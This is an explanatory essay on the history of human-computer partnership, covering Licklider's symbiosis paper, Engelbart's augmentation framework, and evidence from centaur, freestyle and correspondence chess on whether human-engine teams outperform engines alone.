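# Human-computer partnership from Licklider and Engelbart to centaur chess

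## Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960)

Human-computer partnership is the idea that a person and a computer can work on a problem together, in the same sitting, and do better than the person could alone. J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, made the case for it in 1960. The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a broader programme of tools and methods two years later, and from 1998 the chess champion Garry Kasparov turned the idea into a form of competition. Later writers have drawn on this work to argue that people should keep a part in decisions that AI systems could make alone.

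The proposal differed from how most people used computers in 1960. A user wrote a complete program, put it on punched cards and left them at a computer centre, where an operator ran them. The printout came later that day or some days afterwards, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, and the user could not intervene while the program ran. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) asked readers to imagine directing a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over by the time it prints 20 feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic that should be tested by simulation.

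In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" to mean that a human-AI team does better than the human alone, and "synergy" to mean that it does better than either the human or the AI alone. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. That is augmentation, by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was still more accurate. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

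Synergy requires partners who differ, because partners who make the same mistakes cannot correct each other. Complementarity means that they have different strengths or go wrong on different cases. It makes synergy possible but does not guarantee it, because somebody still has to know whose answer to take. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the trouble with the hotel reviews was that people who were worse than the AI at the task were also poor judges of when to overrule it. Usage varies, which can be confusing. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) call a level of performance that neither partner can reach alone "complementary team performance", while *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses "complementarity" for the same result.

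### One man's working hours

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking, found none, and made one with himself as the only subject. He reported that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, to decide or to learn something he needed. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds finding the answer. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they involved.

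Three decades later, Licklider told the historians Aspray and Norberg (1988) another such story in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*. A student's tracking experiments had produced a stack of graphs, but nobody could see a pattern in them. The pattern became obvious when they marked every data point with a heavy blob, laid about a hundred sheets on the floor of a university building, and looked down from a mezzanine.

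A sample of one shows that such a working life existed and provides a hypothesis to test on other people, but it doesn't show how common that life was. Licklider himself hoped that he was not typical and feared that he was. He was also not a neutral observer. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes a manuscript of August 1957 in which he was already proposing a "man-machine system for thinking". The record-keeping took up so much of his time that he dropped the detailed version of the plan. The figure also depends on separating preparing from thinking, and the two may not be so distinct, since a person who plots a graph by hand may learn something from plotting it.

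If the 85% figure is still right, and machines did all of that work instantly while nothing else changed, 100 hours of work would shrink to 15, a speed-up of just under seven times. That is roughly in the range Licklider expected. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had thought interactive computing would multiply productivity by two, three, four or ten.

### The division of labour

Licklider wanted computers to help with two kinds of work that batch processing ruled out. One was formulating problems, where a person works by trial and error and a computer could reveal flaws in the reasoning as they arise. The other was thinking in real time, as in directing a battle.

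Licklider based his case for partnership on the different strengths of people and computers. People, he wrote, are noisy and slow, but they have many channels working in parallel and can change their plans as new information arrives. Computers are fast and accurate, but they do only one or a few elementary operations at a time and keep to their programs. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, devise the models and judge the results. They would remember, for example, that someone had done relevant work around 1947. They would also handle events that are individually very improbable but together too likely to neglect. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, simulate, retrieve, calculate and plot. They could make elementary evaluations of a course of action where the statistics allowed it. They would also help with diagnosis, pattern-matching and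 recognizing relevance where they profitably could, but with a "clearly secondary status".

Licklider wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivations, "of course, at least in the early years". He did not say who would set the goals after that. He also thought it hazardous to generalise about what computers could do, because their capabilities were growing almost daily. His division of labour is therefore best read as applying to the machines of 1960 and their near successors, and it does not support the view that setting goals is permanently a human role.

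Licklider's text is closer to describing mutual dependence than equality between human and computer. His model of symbiosis was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other. He wanted to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague "whose competence supplements your own", but he called the human contributions "leading" ones. A recent review, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), describes the relationship in the paper as a "co-equal partnership", which seems too strong.

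Licklider was also inconsistent about how much the partnership would achieve. In the paper's summary, he predicted that it would work much more effectively than "man alone", which is a claim of augmentation. In the introduction, he went further and described a partnership that would think as no human brain has thought and process data as no existing machine could. In the 1957 manuscript that Kita quotes, he explicitly claimed synergy, writing that people and machine form a more effective system "than either the human or the mechanical parts alone could make". He had not tested any such team. His evidence was a record of his own hours and a list of differences between people and computers, which support complementarity at most.

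### Extended men and extended machines

Licklider placed symbiosis between two other arrangements. The first was the "mechanically extended man", a term he took from a 1954 paper by J.D. North. Here the human operator does all the thinking, supplying the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machinery extends the operator's arm or eye. In the second, engineers try to automate a system completely, fall short, and use people for the functions they could not feasibly automate. Licklider suggested that North might call such systems "humanly extended machines", and said they were not symbiotic.

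Licklider had in mind SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the American air-defence network in which computers combined radar reports with help from operators at consoles. In a 1958 oral report to the Air Force, which Kita found among his papers, Licklider complained that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine". Its designers had brought in many of the operators to do what the computer could not.

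SAGE had many humans in the loop, in the sense that people had to take part in the machine's decisions or could correct them. Licklider did not think this made it a partnership. He distinguished between people who were there because they did their part of the thinking better and people who were there because the engineers had not yet found a way to remove them. This distinction is less firm than he made it sound, because his own division of labour has people stepping in wherever the computer "has no mode or routine" for the situation, which is also work left over from automation. If the machine's routines multiply and the human share does not change in kind, a symbiosis can gradually become a humanly extended machine without anybody deciding that it should.

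### Courses and goals

None of this was possible with the equipment of 1960, and Licklider spent about half the paper on what was missing. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so many users would have to share its time. He imagined a "thinking center" 10 or 15 years off, part library and part computer, linked by wire to its users and to other centers. Its memory had to hold billions of bits and retrieve them by pattern as well as by name. He wanted a desk-surface display on which a person could sketch a rough graph and have the computer tidy it; most machines then offered little beyond an electric typewriter. He guessed that speech recognition with a working vocabulary of about 2,000 words was perhaps five years away.

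Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle, because people instruct computers differently from how they instruct each other. They give a computer each step in order, but they give another person a goal, some reason to pursue it and a way to tell when the job is done. Someone travelling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't write down every turn beforehand but keeps reducing the distance that remains. Licklider saw two ways to bring computers closer to working from goals. Programs might learn to devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, which researchers had so far demonstrated only in principle. Or a person might call up ready-made pieces of program by name and string them together like words, a simpler method that he thought researchers had neglected.

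A machine that accepts goals has to work out the steps itself, which had been part of the human partner's role. The first of the two methods was artificial intelligence research, so Licklider's partnership depended on progress in the field that he expected to end it.

### A forecast with a very wide margin

On the paper's second page, Licklider wrote that symbiosis is "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The word "other" seems to include him among the enthusiasts, although Kita thinks it distinguishes these enthusiasts from the researchers whose programs Licklider had just cited. Before that future, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual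 advances.

Licklider cited an Air Force study group, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980. That left about 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". The estimate was not wholly independent of him. Kita connects it with a 1958 study on whose behalf Licklider had reported a range of 10 to 20 years. He was then competing for Air Force money against plans for fuller automation, so a long interim before machines could think alone suited his case.

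As a prediction of dates the passage excludes very little. Its substance is the order of events, with partnership first and machines alone later, and even the order is open to question. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model a person who holds some information, *H*, and receives a signal, *A*, from an AI. The value *v* of any information is the most by which it could reduce the expected loss from a decision. What the AI can add is then

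*v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)*,

the value of both together less the value of what the person already knew. From this they subtract a penalty for using the advice badly. In their main case the person treats the AI's advice as independent evidence when both have drawn on the same facts, and so counts those facts twice.

The result depends on how far the two sets of information overlap. With little overlap, the assisted person at first beats both the person alone and the AI alone, but the AI alone overtakes the pair as it improves, which is the sequence Licklider described. With a middling overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a better one makes the pair more effective than either alone. With a large overlap, the best arrangement passes directly from the person alone to the AI alone. Amin and colleagues find that in all three cases the AI alone eventually does best if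 it keeps improving and people get no better at using it. This result is theoretical and gives no dates, but it suggests that the length of the interim would depend on how much relevant information people have that the machine lacks, and on whether they learn to use its advice.

### Licklider at ARPA

In October 1962 Licklider went to the Pentagon to run the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), soon known as the Information Processing Techniques Office. The Defense Department wanted better command and control. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he thought it ridiculous to base this on batch processing, since nobody can direct a battle while writing the program for it. He said he got officials to use the phrase "interactive computing" whenever he could. He recalled a budget of about $14 million, of which $7 or $9 million was already committed to the System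 Development Corporation. He pressed that firm to convert its large batch machine to time-sharing.

Licklider gave most of his attention to time-sharing. By Kita's count, eight of the first nine organisations the office funded in 1963 had some connection with it, and four received money for artificial intelligence. Kita finds this priority odd for a champion of interaction, because the shared systems of the day could not support graphics at the user's terminal. When Licklider funded Engelbart, he had him use a shared computer in Santa Monica instead of the local machine Engelbart had proposed, and the first year produced little. Kita thinks Licklider favoured time-sharing because his real goal was his network of thinking centers. In a 1963 memo, Licklider addressed his contractors as members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network". The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, later grew out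 of the same office, although its design was less centralised than his.

Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that much of what he could demonstrate from these two years had begun before he arrived, and that perhaps the best thing he did was to choose his successor, Ivan Sutherland, who had written the drawing program Sketchpad. Sutherland did not share Licklider's doubts about full automation. In a 1965 talk that Kita quotes, he asked what would become of the plan for a semi-automated laboratory, in which a mathematician proves theorems with a computer's help, once a machine could prove new theorems by itself. "It's useless," he answered. He expected that in the distant future interest would move from people and machines working together to computers that sense the world and act on it directly.

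## Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962)

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, asked what already enables people to solve hard problems and how much of it could be redesigned, whereas Licklider had asked which parts of thinking a computer should take on. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Air Force, Engelbart defined his aim as making a person more capable of approaching a complex problem, understanding it well enough for their needs, and solving it. That could mean doing these things faster or better, or doing them at all where the problem had been too hard. He had in mind diplomats, scientists and attorneys working on problems that lasted twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted "a way of life" that combined hunches and trial and error with good notation and electronic aids, rather than isolated tricks.

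Engelbart compared a person who has the aids with the same person without them, which fits what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. He did not compare the aided person with a computer working alone, but in 1962 this hardly mattered. A computer would have done nothing with a diplomat's problem by itself, so a diplomat who did better with the aids than without them would also have done better than the computer alone.

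### A trained person and everything he uses

Engelbart thought that anyone who gets by in a modern society is already heavily augmented. Someone with ordinary senses, muscles and brain who had grown up without cars, libraries or telephones could not drive through traffic, request a book or call a committee meeting. Engelbart sorted what such a person lacks into four classes:

- Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
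- Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols for them.
- Methodology is the set of procedures and strategies a person uses to reach a goal.
- Training brings the person's skill with the other three to the point where they work.

Engelbart called the whole an H-LAM/T system, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". Writing an office memo involves every part of it. The language includes the word "memorandum", which names a concept that the writer and readers share. The artifacts are the paper and typewriter, and the methodology is the order in which the writer plans, composes, copies and distributes the memo. The practice that makes typing automatic would count as training.

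A computer is only one artifact in this system. Engelbart did not want to improve it in isolation because he thought a new tool matters only through the processes in which people use it, and those depend on their concepts, habits and skills. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness. He thought redesigning the rest of the system might bring gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. He expected the market to make these changes slowly, because manufacturers change equipment a little at a time and people change their habits a little in response, so he wanted research to speed them up. The research would have to be experimental, since no existing theory could predict how a redesigned system would perform.

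Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier", which he traced to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, because he did not propose to make anybody cleverer. He later accepted it as long as the amplified intelligence was understood to belong to the whole H-LAM/T system. He attributed intelligence to "synergism", in which parts acting together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. He used the term for combinations of parts from nerve cells upwards, and did not compare any team's performance with that of its members.

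### How a small change spreads

In Engelbart's account, a person's abilities form a hierarchy of processes. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up a letter, and writing is a step in organising a committee or changing a policy. Some processes happen entirely inside the person, some entirely inside an artifact, and the rest combine the two. Somebody also has to choose, order and supervise the steps, an ability Engelbart called the executive capability.

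Engelbart's text-editing example shows how a change low in the hierarchy affects the rest. He imagined a typewriter that prints a hidden code with every character, and a pencil-shaped scanner attached to it by a wire. When the writer runs the scanner along a printed line, the machine types the line again. The device adds only quick copying, but this lets the writer put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them afterwards. Easier drafting lets the writer follow more complicated lines of thought and keep special files that feed into the current work. Those files make more elaborate procedures practical. Changes higher in the hierarchy also affect lower levels, because a new method may make use of a simple ability that had been idle.

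The executive capability uses attention for planning and record-keeping that could otherwise go to the problem itself. *Augmenting Human Intellect* compares it to a chain of contractors who plan, subcontract and supervise, while only those at the bottom produce anything. A person working on a problem has to do both the contractors' work and the production. Engelbart expected significant gains even from a computer that only made the supervising more efficient. Kasparov's later remark about a "better process" in chess concerns the same component, methodology.

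Engelbart's fictional architect shows what a redesigned system might be like. He works at a three-foot-wide screen with a keyboard and a pointer, and the computer is his "clerk". The computer already holds the survey of a steep hillside and draws it in perspective. The architect points to two spots and reads off the distance and the difference in height. He sketches an excavation, specifies a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch walls, and adjusts the structure that appears. When he checks for glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He then follows each future occupant through a day's activities, and the computer combines their movements to show where the building might get congested. He saves the design and his reasoning on a tape, which another architect or the client can explore and annotate. The architect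 still decides what to build, but he sees the consequences of a choice while he can easily change it. Engelbart offered this as an illustration, and it is not evidence that such a system would work.

### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart also believed that new tools would change how people think. He started from an idea he credited to Alfred Korzybski and Benjamin Lee Whorf, that a culture's language limits its view of the world. His own "Neo-Whorfian" hypothesis was that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He wrote that people first manipulated bare concepts and then symbols in the mind, so that a shepherd could remember the number twenty-seven instead of what each sheep looked like. They then began using marks in sand or on paper. Computers would begin a fourth stage, in which a machine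 rearranges the symbols at a person's direction.

To explore the hypothesis he found it simpler to make symbol-handling worse than to make it better. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote out the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." *Augmenting Human Intellect* gives one time for each method:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds |
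| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, writing large | 42 seconds |

The brick made handwriting take more than three times as long. Writing larger recovered some of the speed, but the sentence ran onto another sheet. Engelbart asked how a civilisation would have developed if people could write only this way. He thought the record-keeping behind commerce and government would probably have taken a very different form, and that society would have developed differently as a result. He also thought fewer people would have bothered to work out long arguments, and that symbols would have taken less hand movement to write.

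The experiment timed the writing of one sentence and did not test anyone's thinking. It is plausible that slower writing would lead to different concepts, but this is conjecture, and Engelbart claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for his hypothesis. He also mentioned the counter-argument that a language will adapt if people often need a concept that is hard to express. He answered that English has changed much less since Shakespeare than the lives of its speakers have. That suggests that language changes more slowly than people's lives, but not that this limits what they can think, since by his own account speakers coin new words and give old words new uses.

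Engelbart (1963) left the brick out of the version he published the next year, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*. He instead asked readers to imagine a cheap pocket device that could find any definition in under three seconds. In *Writing Bricks*, Roach (2024) quotes a later talk in which Engelbart said it was "only a matter of happenstance" that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do. Roach reads the brick as a prompt to look beyond familiar designs rather than as an argument for technological determinism, and the brick probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

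The weaker claim that external symbols extend what a person can do has much better support. In slides on Engelbart's report, Nielsen (2015) points out that 427 × 784 is hard for an unaided person and easy with pencil and paper. Engelbart's programme depends on this weaker claim and on people being able to rebuild their methods around new tools. It could succeed even if the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis were false.

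### Bootstrapping

Engelbart proposed to augment computer programmers first, because a programmer can work alone on a realistic problem and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether a policy does. The choice was also strategic. His researchers would be programming too, so they could use each improvement to build the next one, a process known as bootstrapping. He recommended giving four to six people the job of getting better at whatever programming their own research required.

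Engelbart had previously favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but he gave them up to work faster. He argued that if the group was making headway, nobody would need sophisticated measurement to notice, and that if no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time for "more science". This was a reasonable way to build tools quickly, but it was a poor way to find out how much they helped, because the people who had built and practised on them would also be judging them, with no comparison group.

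Engelbart began receiving money for his own laboratory in 1963, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. It became the Augmentation Research Center, which had about 50 staff at its peak by the Computer History Museum's count. The staff built the oN-Line System, or NLS, and used it for their own work at stations with a screen, a keyboard, a five-key handset and a mouse. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system, including the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The event is now called "the mother of all demos". It showed that the group could build working tools years ahead of almost everyone else, but not how much better anyone solved problems with them.

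The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that question in a 2008 exchange, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They argued about whether a small project that improves its own tools could race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone to trying it, with early insight into what computers could do and a skilled team that pursued his plan for years. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". Hanson argued that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He gave no measurements, and the loss of funding makes the case harder to interpret, but the history shows no sign of the runaway improvement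 he was looking for.

Yudkowsky blamed weak feedback. Easier editing removes little of the labour of finding good ideas, so it does little to help anyone invent the next tool. He imagined a gain of 50% that leads to a further 10% and then 1%, for a total of about 67%, by which point the process has nearly stopped. By this argument, how much bootstrapping can achieve depends on how much intellectual work is clerical. Licklider had put that share at 85%, but only for his own work.

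The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* instead argues that research and the market went in a different direction and fell far short of what the framework made possible. If so, nobody has fully tried the framework, and it has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

### One system or two partners

Engelbart credited Licklider's paper with the clearest general case for using modern computers this way. But Licklider had divided the work between two partners according to what each did better, so any advance in machines could reduce the human share, and he expected machines to do all of it eventually. Engelbart instead designed a single system around a trained person, in which roles could shift.

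In the longest scenario in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a user called Joe wants a name and a definition for a new category. The computer asks him a series of questions, basing each on his previous answers, and proposes both after little more than a minute. Joe remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat". This goes beyond the "mechanically extended man" that Licklider had distinguished from symbiosis, because the machine directs the steps while Joe supplies the answers. Joe still began the process for his own purposes, and he can take the result apart afterwards.

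Licklider had described equipment that did not yet exist, while Engelbart wrote that nobody needed to wait for bigger, faster or more "intelligent" computers. He advised giving the experimental user immediate service and leaving improvements in time-sharing to others, so Licklider's insistence on a distant shared machine conflicted with this plan. Engelbart expected machines to keep improving indefinitely and people to keep incorporating them into their methods, and he did not forecast a point at which the person would no longer be part of the work.

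### When the artifact can do the whole task

Engelbart assumed that a human makes the key decision when the system solves a complex problem, and that the system's earlier work prepares him to make it. Suppose instead that the architect's computer, which Engelbart calls a "clerk", could use the survey and the client's wishes to design a better building than any architect could with its help. If only the quality of the building mattered, the best redesign of the system would leave out the architect. But Engelbart's definition of augmentation includes understanding a problem as well as solving it, and an architect who merely accepted the finished plan would gain little understanding and might lose the training on which the system relied.

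Engelbart could best reply that any task is a step in a larger one. In his example, a telephone call is part of calling a committee meeting, which is part of setting a budget policy, which is part of estimating how many staff an organisation needs. A clerk that designs whole buildings would be a new capability within some larger process, such as planning a town, and the planners could reorganise their work around it as the writer did around quick copying. Engelbart's list of the human's roles in the system also includes goal setter and proprietor, "or at least a major stockholder". An owner has to understand enough to tell whether what he owns is serving his purposes, even if it outperforms him. Comprehension therefore has value even when the machine finds better solutions alone.

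This reply holds only as long as people have something to contribute at the next level up, and the framework doesn't guarantee that they will. A machine that can design the buildings may also come to plan the town better than the planners do. The human would then remain in the system as its owner. The system should still serve the owner's purposes, but ownership is no reason to expect that the owner's participation would improve its decisions.

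## Centaur chess from 1998 and the loss of its advantage

Chess provides a direct test of whether a person can improve a machine's decisions, because the goal is fixed and every game has a score. Garry Kasparov, who became world champion in 1985, took up this question after losing to a computer. He narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 but lost the rematch in 1997, and IBM then closed the project. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls thinking that computers are good at what people find hard, and vice versa, and wondering what would happen if the two played as partners. He expected synergy from these complementary strengths and hoped for the highest level of chess ever played.

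Garry Kasparov gave the name advanced chess to a format in which each player consults an engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves, but makes the final choice. In León, Spain, in 1998, he played six such games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, since neither player had to worry about blunders.

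That is plausible, although with only ten games some of the difference may be chance. The match suggests that the player who calculates less well gains more from an engine, but both players had assistance, and neither faced an engine playing without a human.

### Two amateurs with three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a freestyle tournament, open to humans, engines and any combination of them. Players came to call the mixed teams centaurs. By Kasparov's account, the centaurs dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Several groups of grandmasters entered with several computers each, but the winners were two American amateurs using three computers. Kasparov credited them with great skill at "coaching" their machines to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak human with a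 machine and a better process was superior to both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

The 2005 tournament showed that such a result is possible, but it could not show that process was the cause, because nobody varied the process while keeping the people and the computers the same. Kasparov inferred that the amateurs had the better process largely from their win, but in a large field somebody will win partly by luck. A year later, an entry that used Hydra won the second tournament in the series. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) nevertheless presented the 2005 conclusion to *Harvard Business Review* readers as a lesson about people and AI at work.

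Better evidence supports one part of it, that strong chess players do not necessarily make strong centaurs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through conventional, centaur and engine tournaments between 2000 and 2017. They measured chess skill by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score. In conventional games, an extra 183 Elo points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, chess skill had no detectable effect on winning and only a tiny effect on avoiding defeat.

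Earlier success in centaur chess predicted later results. A record one standard deviation better was associated with a chance of winning about 7.6 percentage points higher. Krakowski and colleagues also traced the backgrounds of 12 tournament winners and found that ten had studied computing or data science. Working with engines therefore seems to have been a distinct skill. But the centaurs in this study played only other centaurs, so it doesn't show whether any of them were better than an engine playing alone.

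### What the humans did

Much of the human's work came before the game, in choosing openings. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from a form of chess in which players have days for each move and the international federation (ICCF) allows engines. An opening manual recommended a line that leaves White a pawn ahead. Engines of the time rated the extra pawn highly, but Black could set up a blockade and draw. Edwards instead prepared a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. The engines could not search far enough ahead to determine that this ending was better.

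During a game, the human in a centaur team could run several engines and look more closely at positions where they disagreed. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) also lists the human's tasks as choosing between moves that the engines rated equally, deciding whether an engine should examine one line or several, and managing the clock. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, directed the tournament he was describing.

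One of its games shows how a player could benefit from directing the engines' analysis. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but his engines rated it as no better than a draw. He trusted them and steered into an equal ending. When Nickel later tested the position, the engine Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above the other moves, while Stockfish took three minutes. But when somebody entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the decisive rook sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his move, so he had time to confirm the win if he had suspected it. His opponent noticed it because he happened to see another engine, Komodo, analysing the check.

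Human involvement also had disadvantages. Operating the engines took time, whereas an engine playing alone could think throughout its opponent's turn and often reply at once. Nickel thought that uninterrupted engines sometimes found key moves that centaurs had underestimated or overlooked.

### How well freestyle teams played, 2005–2008

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared freestyle players with engines playing alone. He took 850 performances from the eight tournaments of the main freestyle series and 849 by engines alone in the same years, each at least 100 moves long, and evaluated the moves with a later engine, Stockfish 4. He ranked the performances by how often the player chose the move Stockfish rated highest, and separately by average error, which is how much a move lowered Stockfish's evaluation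 of the player's position.

Freestyle teams clearly led in matching Stockfish's moves, with 8 of the top 10 performances and 85 of the top 100, but fell just short of parity on average error. A matching move counts as zero error, so a team that agrees with Stockfish more often can still have as large an average error if its other moves are worse. One would expect this pattern if humans usually helped but occasionally made a serious mistake, though the rankings do not establish that they did.

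The time limits favoured the engines. Those that did best on average error had two hours for the first 40 moves in their test matches, whereas freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. Regan first did the study with Rybka 3, which may have favoured the freestyle teams because many of them had been using earlier versions of Rybka, so he repeated it with Stockfish. His figures suggest that freestyle teams of this period played at least roughly as well as the engines, with a real advantage on one measure. However, the figures measure the quality of moves as judged by a third party, not the results of games between the two sides.

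### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 supplies such results. Thirty entrants played each other once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds per move, and could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. Counting a draw as half a point, their score was

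*p = (24 + 59/2) / 96 = 0.557*,

or 55.7%. The Elo scale converts an expected score into a rating difference, *D*:

*D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40 points*.

This is a small advantage, about one extra point in every nine games, and chance could account for it. The variance of a single result is

*(24 × 1² + 59 × 0.5²) / 96 − 0.557² ≈ 0.093*,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.305 and, over 96 games, a standard error of 0.305 / √96 ≈ 0.031. A simple 95% interval is therefore 0.557 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or from 49.6% to 61.8%. In Elo terms it runs from about −3 to +84 and just includes equality. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the calculation treats the games as independent although the same teams and engines played many of them.

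The score also depended on the engine:

| Engine | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran Cryptic, a private engine, on unusually powerful computers, and the centaurs had no advantage over it. Perhaps extra hardware could make up for the lack of a human partner, but thirty games against one engine are too few to be sure.

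The centaurs won 24 games, 20 of them with White. White moves first, which is an advantage, and the centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. If they had played each colour equally often at those rates, their overall score would have been 54.4%, equivalent to an advantage of about 31 Elo points. Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one. This fits what is known about their preparation, but the engines also got 9 of their 13 wins with White, so the first move explains part of the pattern.

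The engines also had some human help, since their owners chose them and gave them specially prepared opening books. The 96 games mainly tested whether having a human present during play helps. Centaurs had to enter their moves by hand, so the human could make mistakes in carrying out a decision as well as in reaching it. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists games from the tournament in which a mouse slip or input error changed the result. In one, a wrong queen move allowed checkmate in a drawn position. Another player panicked in time trouble and resigned although he was only slightly worse. Engines had accidents too, and Molina attributes at least one lost draw to a software bug. He was a competitor, and his list includes games between centaurs as well as games against engines, so it does not show how many points centaurs lost to such slips in the 96 games.

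The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams and his helpers, playing as Intagrand, won with 20.5 points out of 29. Three years later, centaurs and engines met again in the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with a prize fund of $20,000. An engine finished first and the best centaur came third. This is the opposite of the 2005 result and calls for the same caution, because it comes from a single event in which the entrants had different hardware.

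### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Most of the later evidence comes from correspondence chess, where nearly all top players use engines and have days to check the engines' suggestions. Wins used to be common. Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner finished the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two wins, one of which resulted from a clerical error.

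He attributes the change to engines that evaluate positions with neural networks, which he says transformed the game within about two years. Before that, he could still win by researching an opening more thoroughly than his opponent. He thought the remaining way to win was to manoeuvre slowly in positions with locked pawns, where a plan may take more moves to work than an engine can calculate ahead. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov and spent about 40 moves provoking a single pawn advance. He believed he could force the next one, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. He chose another plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

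The 33rd final, with 17 players and 136 games, lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), 126 games were drawn, and the other ten were wins only because one player, the former champion A.S. Dronov, died during the event. Ten people share the title. The 34th final began with only 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 who had qualified and were willing to play.

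These results are strong evidence that players with modern engines and plenty of time can almost never beat each other. They are much weaker evidence about what the humans contributed, because every player had an engine and no engine played alone. If accurate play leads to a draw, finalists who saw more than their engines would still have drawn. The results would also have been the same if all 17 had simply copied the engine's first choice.

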